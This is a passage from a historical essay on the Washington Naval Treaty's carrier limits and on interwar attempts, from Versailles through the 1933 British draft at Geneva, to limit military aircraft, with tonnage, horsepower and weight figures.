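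The exception did not raise any country's total tonnage. Two ships of 33,000 tons used 66,000 of the American 135,000, leaving room for two of 27,000 tons and one of 15,000. The ordinary rule would have allowed five of 27,000. Two ships of 33,000 tons would use over four-fifths of Japan's allowance, but Japan still converted two hulls from Hughes's list, the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*. Two such ships would have exceeded the 60,000 tons allowed to France and to Italy, but one of 33,000 tons and one of 27,000 would have fitted exactly.

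Somogyi and Blanton suggest that the treaty may have encouraged such conversions unintentionally. The wording of Article IX shows that the negotiators expected some. But they had allowed navies to put flight decks on some of the largest and fastest hulls in the world, and they may not have expected the results to be so good. Scot MacDonald's *Carrier Evolution IV* (1962) credits the treaty with a "profound effect" on the development of carriers, and quotes Admiral William Sims of the US Navy, who in October 1925 was already calling the fast carrier "the capital ship of the future".

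### Why a hull suited a cap

Carriers, like capital ships, were easy to count. The final limits allowed the five navies nineteen carriers in total, if each navy built to the sizes agreed in December. Each carrier would spend years on a slipway and then in a fitting-out basin, where foreign naval attachés and the press could see it.

The treaty provided for no inspectors and relied on notices that each government had to send the others, giving the date on which it laid a ship's keel, the standard displacement, and the length, beam and draught. A naval architect could check these figures against one another. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, and 35 cubic feet of sea water weigh one long ton. The displacement in tons is therefore length times beam times draught, in feet, times a coefficient for the shape of the hull, divided by 35. A hull that is 800 feet long, 90 feet wide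 and 25 feet deep in the water, and fills 60 per cent of a box with those dimensions, displaces about 30,900 tons. A government that wanted to hide several thousand tons would have had to misreport dimensions that others could partly measure from a photograph.

Smaller errors were easier to hide, or to make in good faith. Braisted describes how the American delegates at Geneva in 1927 were shocked to learn from the British that they had rated their capital ships in "legend" tons, an older national measure, instead of standard tons. The true total was about 604,000 tons. The treaty had listed 580,450, falling to 558,950 once two new ships had replaced four old ones. This discrepancy of 4 to 8 per cent mattered to admirals arguing over parity, but it was too small to hide a whole extra fleet.

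Tonnage is a crude measure of what a warship can do, but negotiators later found it hard to improve on. In 1929 the Americans proposed a formula for cruisers that also counted age and guns. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading expert on arms limitation, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because it could fire faster. He thought a cruiser would keep 60 per cent of its original value at the end of its life, while the General Board put this at 50 per cent. The Board remained convinced that tonnage, counted separately for each class of ship, was the most dependable basis for a limit. If officers of one navy could not agree on figures for a familiar type of ship, five governments would have had much more trouble agreeing on figures for a carrier's aircraft.

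The cap on carriers was also partly a way of protecting the cap on battleships. A 27,000-ton carrier was as big as many battleships of the day. If the treaty had not limited carriers, a navy could have built large, fast hulls, called them carriers and stored heavy turrets to fit later. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* showed that a hull designed for one role could serve in the other. The gun limits and the words "specific and exclusive purpose" look like precautions against disguised battleships, since a limit intended only to restrain air power would not have needed them.

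Warships also had civilian counterparts. At the morning session on 30 December, Katō argued that limits on cruisers would be ineffective unless the powers also considered large merchant ships, and Hughes postponed the question. Article XIV eventually banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The negotiators could leave the world's liners uncounted because fitting one out for war took time and produced a poor substitute for a real warship.

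### Air attack and technical change

The treaty's drafters knew that aircraft threatened battleships. Salmond lists aerial bombs, shells, torpedoes and mines among the dangers that had made new capital ships expensive. Before the conference, Britain had been preparing to build four such ships, each of almost 50,000 tons and costing about £10 million.

Most of the battleships the powers kept dated from before or during the war, and the treaty generally prohibited rebuilding them, so that nobody could turn an old ship into what was really a new one. The main exception was the 3,000-ton allowance for bulges and thicker decks, which applied to carriers as well as capital ships. Side armour and main guns had to stay as they were, except that France and Italy could improve both within limits, and Britain could finish work on *Renown*'s armour.

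The allowance came to about a tenth of the tonnage in both the American and Japanese battle fleets. If the five navies had used it in full on all seventy of their capital ships, they would have added 210,000 tons, slightly more than the American plan had offered the three largest navies for carriers. The delegates were therefore willing to loosen their most important limit to help existing ships survive new weapons.

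They also expected the technology to change in ways they could not specify. Article XXI required the United States to call a conference of all five powers "in view of possible technical and scientific developments", as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. The American plan of November had no such provision. Since the treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, the review was due after August 1931, a few months before the end of the ten-year pause in building capital ships. A government could ask for an earlier conference if it believed that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security.

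The article did not prevent such a conference from adding aircraft to the treaty, but it required the five governments only to meet. The delegates would consider "what changes, if any" were necessary, and any amendment needed the consent of all five governments, including whichever had gained most from the new technology. Until they agreed, the tonnage limits would stay the same, however much carrier aircraft improved. The treaty would run until at least the end of 1936. Any one power could end it for all five with two years' notice, which it could give as early as December 1934.

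## Why the Washington Conference set no limit on aircraft

Before the conference opened, the Americans had decided against limiting naval aircraft. Hughes's plan of 12 November 1921 put "airplane carriers and aircraft" in a single class, but for aircraft it contained only the sentence "The limitation of naval aircraft is not proposed" and a short note, both printed in Harding and Hughes. According to the note, the Americans did not consider limits practicable because a navy could readily adapt special types of commercial aircraft.

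This argument rested on *dual use*, the property of a technology that serves both civil and military ends. The Americans drew the opposite conclusion about merchant ships. In the last paragraph of the plan, they pointed out that merchant shipping would matter more as navies shrank, and asked for rules on converting it for war. They therefore treated the risk of conversion as a reason to regulate merchant ships but leave aircraft alone. The two positions are consistent if converted liners made poor warships and converted airliners made good bombers, which is roughly what the conference's aviation experts went on to argue.

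### The experts' report

These experts formed the conference's air subcommittee and finished their report by 29 December. Aviation Week (1922) published it on 30 January, a week before the powers signed the treaty, under the title "Limitation of Aircraft as to Numbers, Character and Use". Royse quotes much of it in *Aerial Bombardment*.

The experts began with civil aviation. They found it "inconceivable" that governments would limit this means of transport and communication unless they openly meant to reduce each other's air power and so make war less likely. They accepted that a limit would reduce air power, because commercial flying gave a country an aircraft industry and people who could build, fly and maintain aircraft. They called the growth of commercial aviation and of national air power "inseparable".

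They then asked whether a treaty could distinguish civil from military aircraft by their design. A bomber needed range, speed, carrying capacity and the ability to fly high. Airlines needed range for the transatlantic routes the experts expected, speed to compete with other forms of transport, and room for passengers or goods. They might even benefit from flying high, once engineers had found a way to use the thin upper air. Manufacturers could also design a commercial aircraft to be converted for war with only small changes, "or even with none at all". Air forces used aircraft for so many purposes that they could use most efficient commercial types.

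Only after this did the experts consider limiting military aircraft directly. They concluded that it was "not practicable at the present time" for heavier-than-air craft, which meant aeroplanes and seaplanes but not airships, and they gave four reasons:

1. They could find no basis for dividing an allowance of aircraft among the powers.
2. They could not devise a sound technical method of limitation.
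3. Any such method would be difficult to enforce.
4. Air power and the commercial aircraft industry depended on each other, and it was not practicable to limit the industry.

The experts gave most weight to aviation's link with industry, which they called the "one insuperable objection" to every method of limiting aircraft. A government that wanted more air power than the treaty allowed could expand its civil aviation as much as it liked.

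### Dividing up an allowance

Hughes had started from the navies' existing strength in limiting capital ships, but the experts rejected this approach for aircraft because the five air services were in such different states. Royse reports that France had 152 squadrons in 1922 and a programme for 258. Britain had cut its air force to 21 squadrons after the war and had 32 by December 1922, 15 of them overseas. Freezing existing strengths would have made the French lead permanent just as Britain was starting to worry about it.

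The experts also considered allotting aircraft by the size of each power's army and navy, on the theory that aircraft were auxiliaries to the older services. The table below illustrates the naval half of this idea by applying the capital ship ratio to aircraft, with the American total as the base. It uses estimates by Major General Mason Patrick, head of the US Army's air service. Royse prints these estimates beside others for January 1922, but Patrick gave them to a presidential board that met in 1925, so they may describe a slightly later date.

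| Power | Patrick's estimate of aircraft | Allowance on the capital ship ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,025 | 1,025 | None |
| British Empire | 1,000 | 1,025 | +25 |
| Japan | 800 | 615 | −185 |
| France | 1,900 | 342 | −1,558 |
| Italy | 800 | 342 | −458 |

France would have lost 82 per cent of its aircraft, while the United States would have lost none and Britain would have gained a few. Even the more generous carrier ratio would have left France with only about 456 aircraft. The naval treaty, by contrast, did not require France to scrap any capital ships, as Salmond pointed out, because its battle fleet was already small enough.

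Royse thought that France would hardly have accepted shares of aircraft based on the older services. That is surely right if the shares had been set by navy size. If they had been set by army size, the British and Americans would have had reason to object, since France had one of the largest armies in the world. The experts did not act on the idea.

The powers would also have struggled to agree on how many aircraft each already had. In 1922 the British air secretary, Frederick Guest, counted 1,938 machines in the Royal Air Force. Only 773 of these were in active use, and about 70 per cent of those, or roughly 540, were fit to fly. Britain's total could therefore vary by a factor of more than three, depending on which aircraft were counted. By comparison, the later quarrel over British battleship tonnage concerned a discrepancy of 4 to 8 per cent.

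Estimates of foreign air forces were worse. Royse cites Patrick for two totals for Italy, 800 and 1,860. In March 1922, members of Parliament put French air strength at about six times Britain's, on average. Sir Samuel Hoare, later air secretary, put it at ten times, but by Patrick's figures it was less than twice. Guest told the Commons in May that such a comparison was "most difficult to calculate", because it depended on armament and fighting power as well as on squadrons, machines and men (Hansard, 1922). The experts drew up tables of authorized and actual strength, which Aviation Week published on the day the powers signed the treaty. But the experts warned that no table could give a complete estimate of air power, since so much of it lay outside the armed forces.

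Finally, the powers wanted different things from their aircraft. The experts expected some governments to use large air forces for coast defence and others to rely on older methods. They thought the "substitution of air forces for other forms of force" was likely to be considerable. *Substitution* here means moving effort from one weapon to another that can do some of the same work. A treaty that limits only the first weapon gives governments an extra reason to do this. The experts foresaw substitution but treated it as a difficulty in setting each power's share, and Royse does not quote them on how it might affect a treaty that limited only ships.

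### What to count, and how to check it

The simplest method was to limit the number of aircraft, but the experts objected that this would lead to "competitive building of aircraft of greater and greater power and size". According to Royse's figures, the standard French bomber of the time carried about 700 pounds of bombs, and the French were experimenting with machines meant to carry 13,000 pounds, as much as eighteen standard bombers could carry.

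The experts accepted that aircraft, like capital ships, would need limits on both number and characteristics. But limiting the size or performance of military aircraft would achieve little if civil aircraft could be as large and fast as their makers wished, so commercial aviation was again the obstacle.

The experts also considered limits on tonnage, horsepower, types of aircraft and engine, personnel and budgets. Royse mentions only "ordinary objections" to these, but most are easy to reconstruct. A cap on total horsepower would discourage very large bombers, but a better wing or propeller would get more performance from the same engine. Tonnage had a similar weakness, because aircraft designers were still learning how to build in metal. It worked tolerably for warships because their designs changed slowly and their weight roughly followed the guns and armour they could carry.

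Personnel numbers would have been a misleading measure of air strength. By Patrick's estimates, Britain had 32,000 people for 1,000 aircraft and France had 36,000 for 1,900. Under a limit on personnel, the two air forces would have counted as nearly equal, although France had almost twice as many aircraft.

Budgets were hard to compare because governments organised aviation differently. Italy's war ministry ran all flying, civil and military, and Japan's war minister also controlled civil aviation. The French government paid airlines 1.6 million francs in subsidies in 1919 and 45.4 million in 1922, and Royse says the money built up a large reserve of aircraft and pilots. The United States paid no subsidies apart from $3.55 million for the air mail up to 1922. A limit on military budgets would have missed the French subsidies, while a limit on all aviation spending would have covered the American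 air mail.

Even if the powers had agreed on a method, limits on aircraft would have been harder to enforce than limits on ships. Unlike battleships, aircraft fitted into ordinary sheds, and factories built them quickly. Mitchell put French production at 500 a month, a rate at which France could have replaced the 1,558 aircraft in the table in just over three months. Another estimate, of 150 a month for 1921, would make it about ten months. The Spectator (1922) argued that people mattered more than machines, since a stock of aircraft would be worn out and obsolete in eighteen months. It recommended that Britain build up knowledge and skill, which no treaty could easily count, through regular civil flying.

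Despite these difficulties, the Allies imposed technical rules on the aircraft that Germany could build. *German Aircraft* reports that German manufacturers were complaining about these rules in 1922. Germany had to accept rules that others wrote and checked because it had lost the war, whereas the five powers at Washington would have had to agree to such rules for their own aircraft.

### How much civil aviation mattered

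Civil fleets were still small when the experts wrote, so converting them to military use could not have cancelled out a limit in 1922. Aviation Week reported that France's civil fleet had grown from 46 aeroplanes to 258 in three years. If a treaty had cut French military aircraft to 342, and France had then pressed its whole civil fleet into war service, it would have had 600 machines, compared with 2,158 before the cut.

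It might have done so later. If the French civil fleet had kept growing at the same rate, it would have passed 1,900 aircraft in about three and a half years, and the naval treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936. Growth from such a small base is weak evidence of later growth, and American civil aviation was hardly growing at all. Still, the experts' case was stronger as a forecast than as a description of 1921, because a government could deliberately expand civil flying, as they said, and France was already spending heavily to do it.

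The dual-use argument was weakest for carrier aircraft. No airline needed a plane that could land on a ship's deck or drop a torpedo, so the five powers could have tried to limit carrier aircraft alone, by number or weight. Royse mentions no such proposal. Perhaps the delegates thought the cap on carriers already covered these aircraft, since each ship could hold only so many. The cap would have limited their number at sea, but not their range or load.

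### Airships and pilots

The experts restricted their negative conclusion to heavier-than-air craft. Royse does not give their reasons for leaving out airships, but airships, like battleships, were enormous and expensive, and they needed sheds that were visible from miles away. An airship's volume was also a fair measure of what it could lift. A cubic metre of hydrogen lifts a little over a kilogram, so an airship of 100,000 cubic metres could lift about 110 tonnes, including its own weight.

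Governments did use volume in this way. In March 1922 Aviation Week reported that the Council of Ambassadors, the Allied body that supervised the peace terms, had refused an American claim to a new German Zeppelin of 100,000 cubic metres. The Washington treaty nevertheless set no limit on airships. A cap on airships alone would have saved little, and aeroplanes could have taken over their work.

Italy suggested another way to avoid having to define a military aircraft. In a note attached to the conference's resolution on the laws of war, it argued that a treaty could limit air power by limiting the number of pilots in each permanent military establishment. The idea had merit because pilots took time to train, their names were on a payroll, and a government could not use more aircraft at once than it had people to fly them. It would also have let airlines carry on as before.

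But the word "permanent" left a large loophole. A country with compulsory service could train pilots for a year or two and then move them into the reserve, where they would not count. Subsidised airlines could employ many more. The limit would also have shared a weakness with a cap on the number of aircraft, since each pilot could fly a bigger and faster machine every few years. The conference did not take up the proposal, though it was probably the most practical one anyone made for limiting aeroplanes.

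### Practicability and policy

The experts answered only whether limits on aircraft were practicable. They wrote that whether limits were desirable was "a matter of policy", which the main committee of delegates would have to settle.

The delegates seem never to have debated whether they would have wanted limits on aircraft if the experts had found a method. They capped carriers on 30 December and discussed the air report by 9 January. *Naval Holiday*, a press cable of that date, reports no such debate, but says that several delegates hoped a future conference would have more success. The delegates then resolved that it was impracticable "at present" to impose effective limits on the number or characteristics of aircraft, commercial or military.

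Comparing aircraft with submarines and poison gas shows how far practicability decided such questions. Early in December, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Limiting War Weapons* (1921), British officials thought that much of the case against submarines also applied to poison gas and bombing aeroplanes. But nations could not stop making chemicals in peacetime, and commercial aeroplanes could be used in war, whereas submarines had no commercial use.

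On this reasoning, submarines should have been the easiest of the three to limit, but the powers did not agree on a limit. After an attempt to abolish submarines failed, Hughes proposed lower tonnages than in his original plan. Britain was willing to accept them, but France insisted on about 90,000 tons. By contrast, the five powers signed a treaty that banned the use of gas in war altogether, although it never came into force because France did not ratify it. Royse reports that the experts on chemical warfare had advised that the only practicable step was to prohibit the use of gas against cities and other non-combatants. A ban on use is easier to write than a limit on stocks, but it is also easier to break. Even so, the delegates were willing to go further than their experts advised on gas, but not on aircraft.

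They could have restricted the use of aircraft in the same way. The American and Japanese representatives said they were ready to discuss a draft code of rules for air warfare, but the British, French and Italians said they were not. Royse attributes the split to geography, since oceans protected the United States and Japan from bombers, while the European powers could already bomb one another's cities and factories. When Carlo Schanzer of Italy proposed to reaffirm the Hague rules against bombarding undefended towns, the American delegate Elihu Root replied that those rules had not taken air attack into account. The conference referred the subject to a commission of jurists.

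### Other explanations

*French air superiority.* France had the strongest motive to resist limits on aircraft. Together with its allies Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Poland, it had about 260 squadrons, and Royse estimates that the rest of Europe had hardly half that strength. He also argues that no state in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The capital ship agreement is consistent with this, because the three largest navies made their cuts together and kept their relative positions, but no similar bargain was available for aircraft.

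French resistance would probably have defeated any serious proposal to limit aircraft, but there is little evidence that it did so at Washington. Royse infers the French attitude from French strength and quotes no French refusal of a limit. The Americans had already ruled out a limit on the opening day, before the French delegates could object. Britain had the most to gain from restraining French bombers, yet it joined France in declining to discuss rules for their use.

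*Service interests.* Aviation officers were unlikely to recommend less aviation. The US Army's air service had just asked Congress for $60 million and received $19.2 million. Naval officers also wanted more aircraft, whatever they thought the bombing tests had shown about battleships. These interests may have made the experts more inclined to find difficulties in limiting aircraft. But Hughes had overruled his own admirals on the size of the battle fleet, and he could have overruled the airmen too if he had cared enough about limiting aircraft.

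*Low cost.* Cost better explains why the conference set no limit on aircraft. According to the treaty's preamble, the powers wanted to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament", and aircraft were a small part of that burden. The Royal Air Force received £9.4 million in 1922–23, about 8 per cent of British defence spending, while the navy received £56.2 million. One of the four battleships Britain had planned would have cost more than the whole air force did that year.

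The American figures are similar. In April 1922 Aviation Week reported that a House committee had approved $7,866,500 for naval aviation, less than half of the $17 million the president had endorsed. The fifteen capital ships on Hughes's scrapping list had already cost over $330 million. Congress could spend less on aircraft without other countries' agreement, but it was much harder to stop building battleships while Japan and Britain continued.

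Some of the people involved did underestimate aircraft. In 1922, Commander John P. Jackson wrote in *Employment and Tactics of Aircraft in Naval Warfare* that ideas about using air forces with fleets could "hardly be said to have crystallized". As late as 1925, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute argued that a battle fleet could control the sea while staying beyond the reach of aircraft based at an enemy port. Hansard records a member complaining in a March 1923 Commons debate that the public and students of naval and military strategy were slow to recognize the importance of air power.

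The experts at Washington, by contrast, expected transatlantic airlines, flight at high altitude and the replacement of other forces by air forces, and they predicted that a cap on numbers would produce bigger machines. In March 1922 Aviation Week quoted the view of Edwin Denby, the American navy secretary, that a fleet without adequate air strength would be "little better than none at all". Denby and the experts knew that aircraft would improve, but they had no reliable idea how fast. The treaty scheduled a review of technical developments after eight years, which suggests that the delegates thought they had time.

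The Americans and the experts probably believed the reasons they gave. The American note of November and the December report make the same central argument, and the facts of the time partly support it. But the difficulty of limiting aircraft does not fully explain why nobody at the conference tried harder. Governments had come to Washington to save money on battleships, and a limit on aircraft would have meant a long quarrel with France for a small saving.

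### Salmond's criticism

In his report of 24 July 1922, less than six months after the signing of the naval treaty, Salmond called it "a matter for regret" that the conference had found it impossible to limit either the construction or the use of aircraft. He considered the future development of military aviation a menace to civilization. He also argued that the growing power of aircraft, a danger to warships, "renders uncertain the future efficiency of those fleets" that the treaty regulated.

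This was a stronger objection than saying that the treaty had left something out. The five powers had bargained for weeks over shares of capital ship tonnage, assuming that tonnage would remain a measure of naval strength. If aircraft could sink battleships, the agreed shares would stay the same but become a worse measure of that strength each year. Salmond did not claim to know when that would happen, and he did not propose a way to limit aircraft that the experts had missed.

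He based his criticism on what the delegates already knew. A year later, the public was already forgetting this point. *An Air Limitations Conference Would End the Crazy Race for International Supremacy* (1923), an editorial published on 17 August, the day the naval treaty came into force, described the arming of the air as a problem that had "passed unnoted in 1921".

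## Attempts to limit aircraft, from Versailles to Geneva

The experts at Washington found that limits on aircraft were not practicable at the time, but the Allies were already writing such limits for Germany and enforced them until 1926. The League of Nations then spent eight years trying to draft limits that every country would accept.

### The rules for German aircraft

Under Article 198 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, Germany's armed forces "must not include any military or naval air forces" (State Department, *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*). Germany could keep up to a hundred unarmed seaplanes until October 1919 to search for mines, but no airships.

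Because Germany could still have civil aircraft, the Allies needed a way to tell them from military ones. The State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)* records that on 8 June 1921 the Conference of Ambassadors, which included Britain, France, Italy and Japan, approved seven of nine rules for this purpose.

Germany accepted the rules in May 1922. They treated an aeroplane as military if it could fly without a pilot, had fittings for weapons, or exceeded any of several performance limits. A civil aeroplane could not climb above 4,000 metres, fly faster than 170 kilometres an hour at 2,000 metres, or lift more than 600 kilograms, including its crew and instruments. Hansard (1923) adds that the rules covered engine power and fuel capacity. The limits on load and fuel restricted the bombs an aeroplane could carry and the distance it could fly, while those on speed and height made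 it easier for fighters to catch.

The Washington experts had pointed out that airlines and air forces wanted the same qualities in an aircraft. The Allies accepted this and imposed rules that made German airliners worse. German manufacturers protested that the rules held back commercial flying and encouraged dangerous designs. Their association's director also asked what use seaplanes would be for attack without warships or carriers.

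The performance limits were not very strict for aircraft that attacked ships. The Sopwith Cuckoo of 1918 carried a torpedo and one pilot, together weighing about 530 kilograms, and flew at less than 160 kilometres an hour. It would have met the speed limit, and perhaps the load limit too, if fuel did not count as load. Its torpedo gear would still have made it military, but a government could remove the gear and refit it later.

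The limits were soon out of date. In March 1924 Germany asked the Allies to relax them because aviation had progressed since 1922. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Allied experts had unanimously agreed to some changes (Hansard, *German aviation restrictions*, 1925). In June 1925, fifteen months after Germany's request, the Allies raised the speed limit to 180 kilometres an hour and the load limit by half, to 900 kilograms.

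An Allied Committee of Guarantee supervised the rules from 1922, but Germany soon gained bargaining power because Allied aircraft had a right to fly over its territory only until 1 January 1923. That April, while French troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany ordered its officials to confiscate unauthorised commercial aircraft, and they eventually took fourteen French ones. A member of Parliament told Chamberlain in 1925 that the difficulty of flying over Germany was among the greatest obstacles to European commercial aviation.

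By April 1926 the negotiators had agreed on air routes, according to *An Air-Service Question*, a Reuters report. They were still arguing over the aircraft rules because Germany wanted its airlines to be allowed to employ former air force officers. France and Belgium signed air agreements with Germany in May, and the Allies dissolved the committee on 1 September, a week before Germany joined the League. The order of events suggests that the Allies gave up supervision partly to get their air routes.

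Germany still could not have an air force. *German Holds Control of Air*, an undated newspaper item that probably describes the German regulations of 1926, lists bans on armour, weapon mountings, remote control and military training for pilots. Factories also needed a licence.

From 1925 to 1933 the German army evaded the Versailles ban on military aircraft by secretly training airmen and testing aircraft at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. German firms also built aircraft in other countries. At home, as the State Department notes, commercial aviation "made rapid strides after 1926", which kept factories working and crews in practice. Germany announced its new air force in March 1935, and the following year Junkers 52s, designed as transports, dropped bombs in Spain.

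The Allies had therefore found a usable line between civil and military aircraft, though it did some harm to German airlines. The line did little to stop Germany from acquiring skill, and most of the evasion did not involve building aeroplanes just under the limits.

### Numbers and horsepower

The League's Preparatory Commission began work in 1926 on a draft treaty for a general disarmament conference. It had to find limits that governments would accept for themselves. The United States and Germany took part without belonging to the League, and Germany's own rules were one basis for the study of civil and military aviation.

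In April 1927 the Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported a Swedish proposal to limit both the number of aircraft and their total horsepower. If a treaty limited only numbers, states would build larger bombers, as the Washington experts had predicted, and if it limited only horsepower, they could build many small machines.

Suppose a state is allowed 500 aeroplanes and a total of 250,000 horsepower. It could build 500 aeroplanes of 500 horsepower each, or 100 bombers of 1,500 horsepower and 400 fighters of 250. If it wanted only the large bombers, it could build only 166. The state could still choose its mix of aircraft, but each large one would leave less horsepower for the rest.

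The commission adopted this formula in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) and added a limit on total volume for airships. However, the article on measuring horsepower was unfinished and referred to "the following rules" without listing any.

The League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932) explain the gap. France had proposed running each engine for two separate hours at standard sea-level pressure and 15°C and averaging its power. Britain and Canada thought no measure of horsepower would be a satisfactory basis for a limit. The Americans objected that technical methods were changing so quickly that a rule chosen in 1930 might be unacceptable by the time the conference met. Testing at sea-level pressure also would not show how well an engine kept its power at high altitude, which depended on its supercharger, a pump that forced in extra air.

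In 1931 a committee of experts produced a formula that estimated an engine's power partly from its weight. The Italians wanted to refine it with six constants, depending on whether the engine was a diesel, whether it was cooled by air or liquid, and whether it had reduction gearing. Supercharged engines would need a further correction. The Italians also wanted to convert between the weights of magnesium and aluminium parts at a ratio of about 1.4, because otherwise a manufacturer could change an engine's rating by changing the metal.

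Even a perfect measure of horsepower would have missed much of the improvement in aircraft. At a given engine power, top speed rises roughly with the cube root of any reduction in drag, so a designer who halved the drag could gain about 26 per cent. Range does not depend directly on horsepower at all. For a propeller aircraft it is approximately

range = (propeller efficiency ÷ fuel used per unit of work) × (lift ÷ drag) × ln(weight at take-off ÷ weight with empty tanks).

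Better propellers, cleaner shapes and lighter structures would all increase range without using any more of a state's allowance.

States could also keep aircraft outside the count. The commission voted nine to eight to extend the limit from aircraft in service to complete machines in immediate reserve. Germany objected that this left governments free to store as many unassembled aircraft as they liked. The British proposed limiting spending on air equipment because they expected "very great developments in size, cost and destructiveness". A spending limit would have restricted some improvements that a horsepower limit did not, but the proposal failed by five votes to six, with thirteen abstentions.

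The commission copied the Washington rule on merchant ships almost word for word, barring governments from preparing civil aircraft in peacetime for the installation of weapons. The Soviet delegation had wanted governments to be obliged to stop private companies from adapting aircraft, but the ban did not require this. Captain Fisher had pointed out in 1928, in the introduction to *Aerial Bombardment*, that if nations gave up their weapons, the nation with the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air.

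### The Geneva Air Commission

The disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. In April it asked its Air Commission which air weapons were the most offensive, the most effective against national defence and the most threatening to civilians. If the commission could identify such weapons, the conference might set a qualitative limit, banning those aircraft and letting states keep the rest.

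Germany answered that all military aviation belonged in all three categories. The Allies had disarmed Germany, so it would lose nothing if everyone else gave up their air forces, and if they refused, it would have a better case for rearming. The commission rejected the German amendment by 22 votes to 7. The commission also could not ban bombers by name, because several important countries used the same aeroplanes for bombing and scouting.

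The delegates turned to measurements instead. They unanimously accepted a provisional definition of unladen weight as the weight of an aeroplane equipped to fly, but without its crew, fuel, oil, coolant or military equipment. Inspectors could check this on a scale. Eighteen delegations thought measuring unladen weight was sufficient. Another 21 also wanted to measure horsepower and wing area, since an aeroplane of the same unladen weight could lift much more with a stronger engine or a different wing. The eighteen replied that manufacturers could easily alter both, especially the engine, and that the extra rules might hold back sound technical development.

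Italy proposed combining these measurements. An aeroplane with a lot of horsepower per square metre of wing is likely to be a fast fighter, while one with a large wing for its engine is better at lifting loads. Italy would therefore have classed a single-seater as offensive if it weighed more than 650 kilograms, had more than 200 horsepower, and had less than 16 horsepower per square metre of wing. It would also have classed nearly every aeroplane with two or more seats as offensive, except light trainers.

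Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and four other countries examined aircraft then in use and suggested two limits. They considered almost every aeroplane above 1,500 to 1,600 kilograms unladen to be offensive. They considered no aeroplane offensive if it had an unladen weight of at most 600 kilograms, no more than 200 horsepower and no more than 25 square metres of wing. They could not find a simple rule for aeroplanes between these limits. The Dutch also noted that an attacker could divide a load of bombs among many smaller aeroplanes, so a weight limit would be much weaker without a limit on numbers.

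The load an aircraft needed also depended on its target. The commission estimated that an aeroplane needed a torpedo of 800 to 1,000 kilograms or at least 1,250 kilograms of bombs to attack warships. But any aircraft that could reach a city carrying more than its pilot might be effective against it with gas or incendiary bombs. A limit on size could therefore protect fleets more than civilians, and the delegates at Geneva were mainly worried about civilians.

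Carriers caused a smaller dispute. The commission found, by 16 votes to 2, that a ship's mobility increased the offensive possibilities of the aircraft aboard. The United States and Portugal voted against. The Americans argued that a carrier aeroplane was no more offensive than one stationed near a land frontier, and Britain agreed. The two countries with the largest carrier allowances under the Washington treaty were resisting a finding that might have singled out carrier aircraft.

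The technical votes also followed political lines. All seven supporters of the German amendment (Austria, Bulgaria, China, Germany, Hungary, Turkey and the Soviet Union) wanted the three measurements, while Britain, France, Japan and the United States wanted only weight. Italy and several neutral countries voted with the seven, so the split was not only about German rearmament. Still, governments had reasons that had little to do with engineering for preferring one measure over another.

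In July the conference agreed in principle to abolish bombing from the air, provided it could find measures to make the ban effective. In October its rapporteur, Salvador de Madariaga, wrote in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) that a ban on attacking civilians would be "purely theoretical" without further limits on bombing. He wanted another committee to work out the limits on aircraft and then set the permitted numbers.

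### The British draft of 1933

On 16 March 1933, Britain proposed limits on both the weight and the number of military aeroplanes. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) allowed military aeroplanes of up to three tons unladen and dropped the limit on total horsepower. The six largest air powers could each have 500 in service, plus a quarter as many in immediate reserve. States had five years to cut their fleets to the permitted numbers and destroy overweight aeroplanes, with half of these cuts due by the end of June 1936.

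| Power | Carrier tonnage, 1922 treaty | Aeroplanes in service, 1933 draft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | 500 |
| Britain | 135,000 | 500 |
| Japan | 81,000 | 500 |
| France | 60,000 | 500 |
| Italy | 60,000 | 500 |
| Soviet Union | Not a party | 500 |
| Germany | Not a party | 0 |

The draft would have replaced the arms clauses of Versailles, putting Germany under the same treaty as everyone else. But it did not list Germany, and it froze unlisted countries at their strength of 1 January 1933, which for Germany officially meant no military aircraft. France and its allies Belgium, Poland and Czechoslovakia could have 1,050 between them.

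The seven countries had considered almost every aeroplane above a certain weight offensive, and the treaty's limit was about twice that weight. Troop carriers and flying boats could exceed the limit if governments reported them each year. This was a considerable exception for navies, because a large flying boat could search for ships and bomb them. A government could also suspend almost any part of the treaty if it decided that a change of circumstances threatened its security. It could not suspend the ban on bombing, but that ban already had an exception for "police purposes in certain outlying regions".

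Judging by the aircraft of 1941, the 1933 draft's three-ton limit would have restricted land-based bombers much more than carrier aircraft. The Japanese carrier aircraft that attacked Pearl Harbor that December weighed less than two and a half tons empty, while the land-based bombers that sank *Prince of Wales* three days later weighed roughly five tons or more. Nobody in 1933 could have known this, and the draft would have expired by 1941 unless the powers had renewed it.

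The British proposed an international register of civil aircraft and would have let League inspectors examine any of them at reasonable times. If an inspector found military features, the government concerned would have to suspend the aircraft's licence. France had gone further in 1932, proposing to place civil aviation and bombers at the disposal of the League or another international authority, according to the League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932). The British draft left open the complete abolition of military aircraft, provided that an effective way to supervise civil aircraft could be found first.

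Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks petered out in 1934 without a treaty. The immediate cause was a political dispute in which Germany demanded equal treatment and France would not disarm without firmer guarantees of its security. Technical disputes had used up time, but by then the delegates had a workable definition of weight and a table of numbers, and could have adopted both as a rough compromise. In February 1935 a member of Parliament asked whether a proposed air pact would use the British figures and give Germany 500 aeroplanes too. Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, replied that the talks had not gone far enough for him to say (Hansard, 1935). Germany announced its air force the following month.

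### The four Washington reasons

*No basis for dividing an allowance.* Britain proposed equal numbers for the six large powers, which showed that a government could propose shares without measuring anyone's existing air strength. Agreeing on shares was still hard, because Germany would not accept permanent inferiority and France feared German equality. The Washington experts were right about the outcome, although the obstacle was less technical than their wording suggested.

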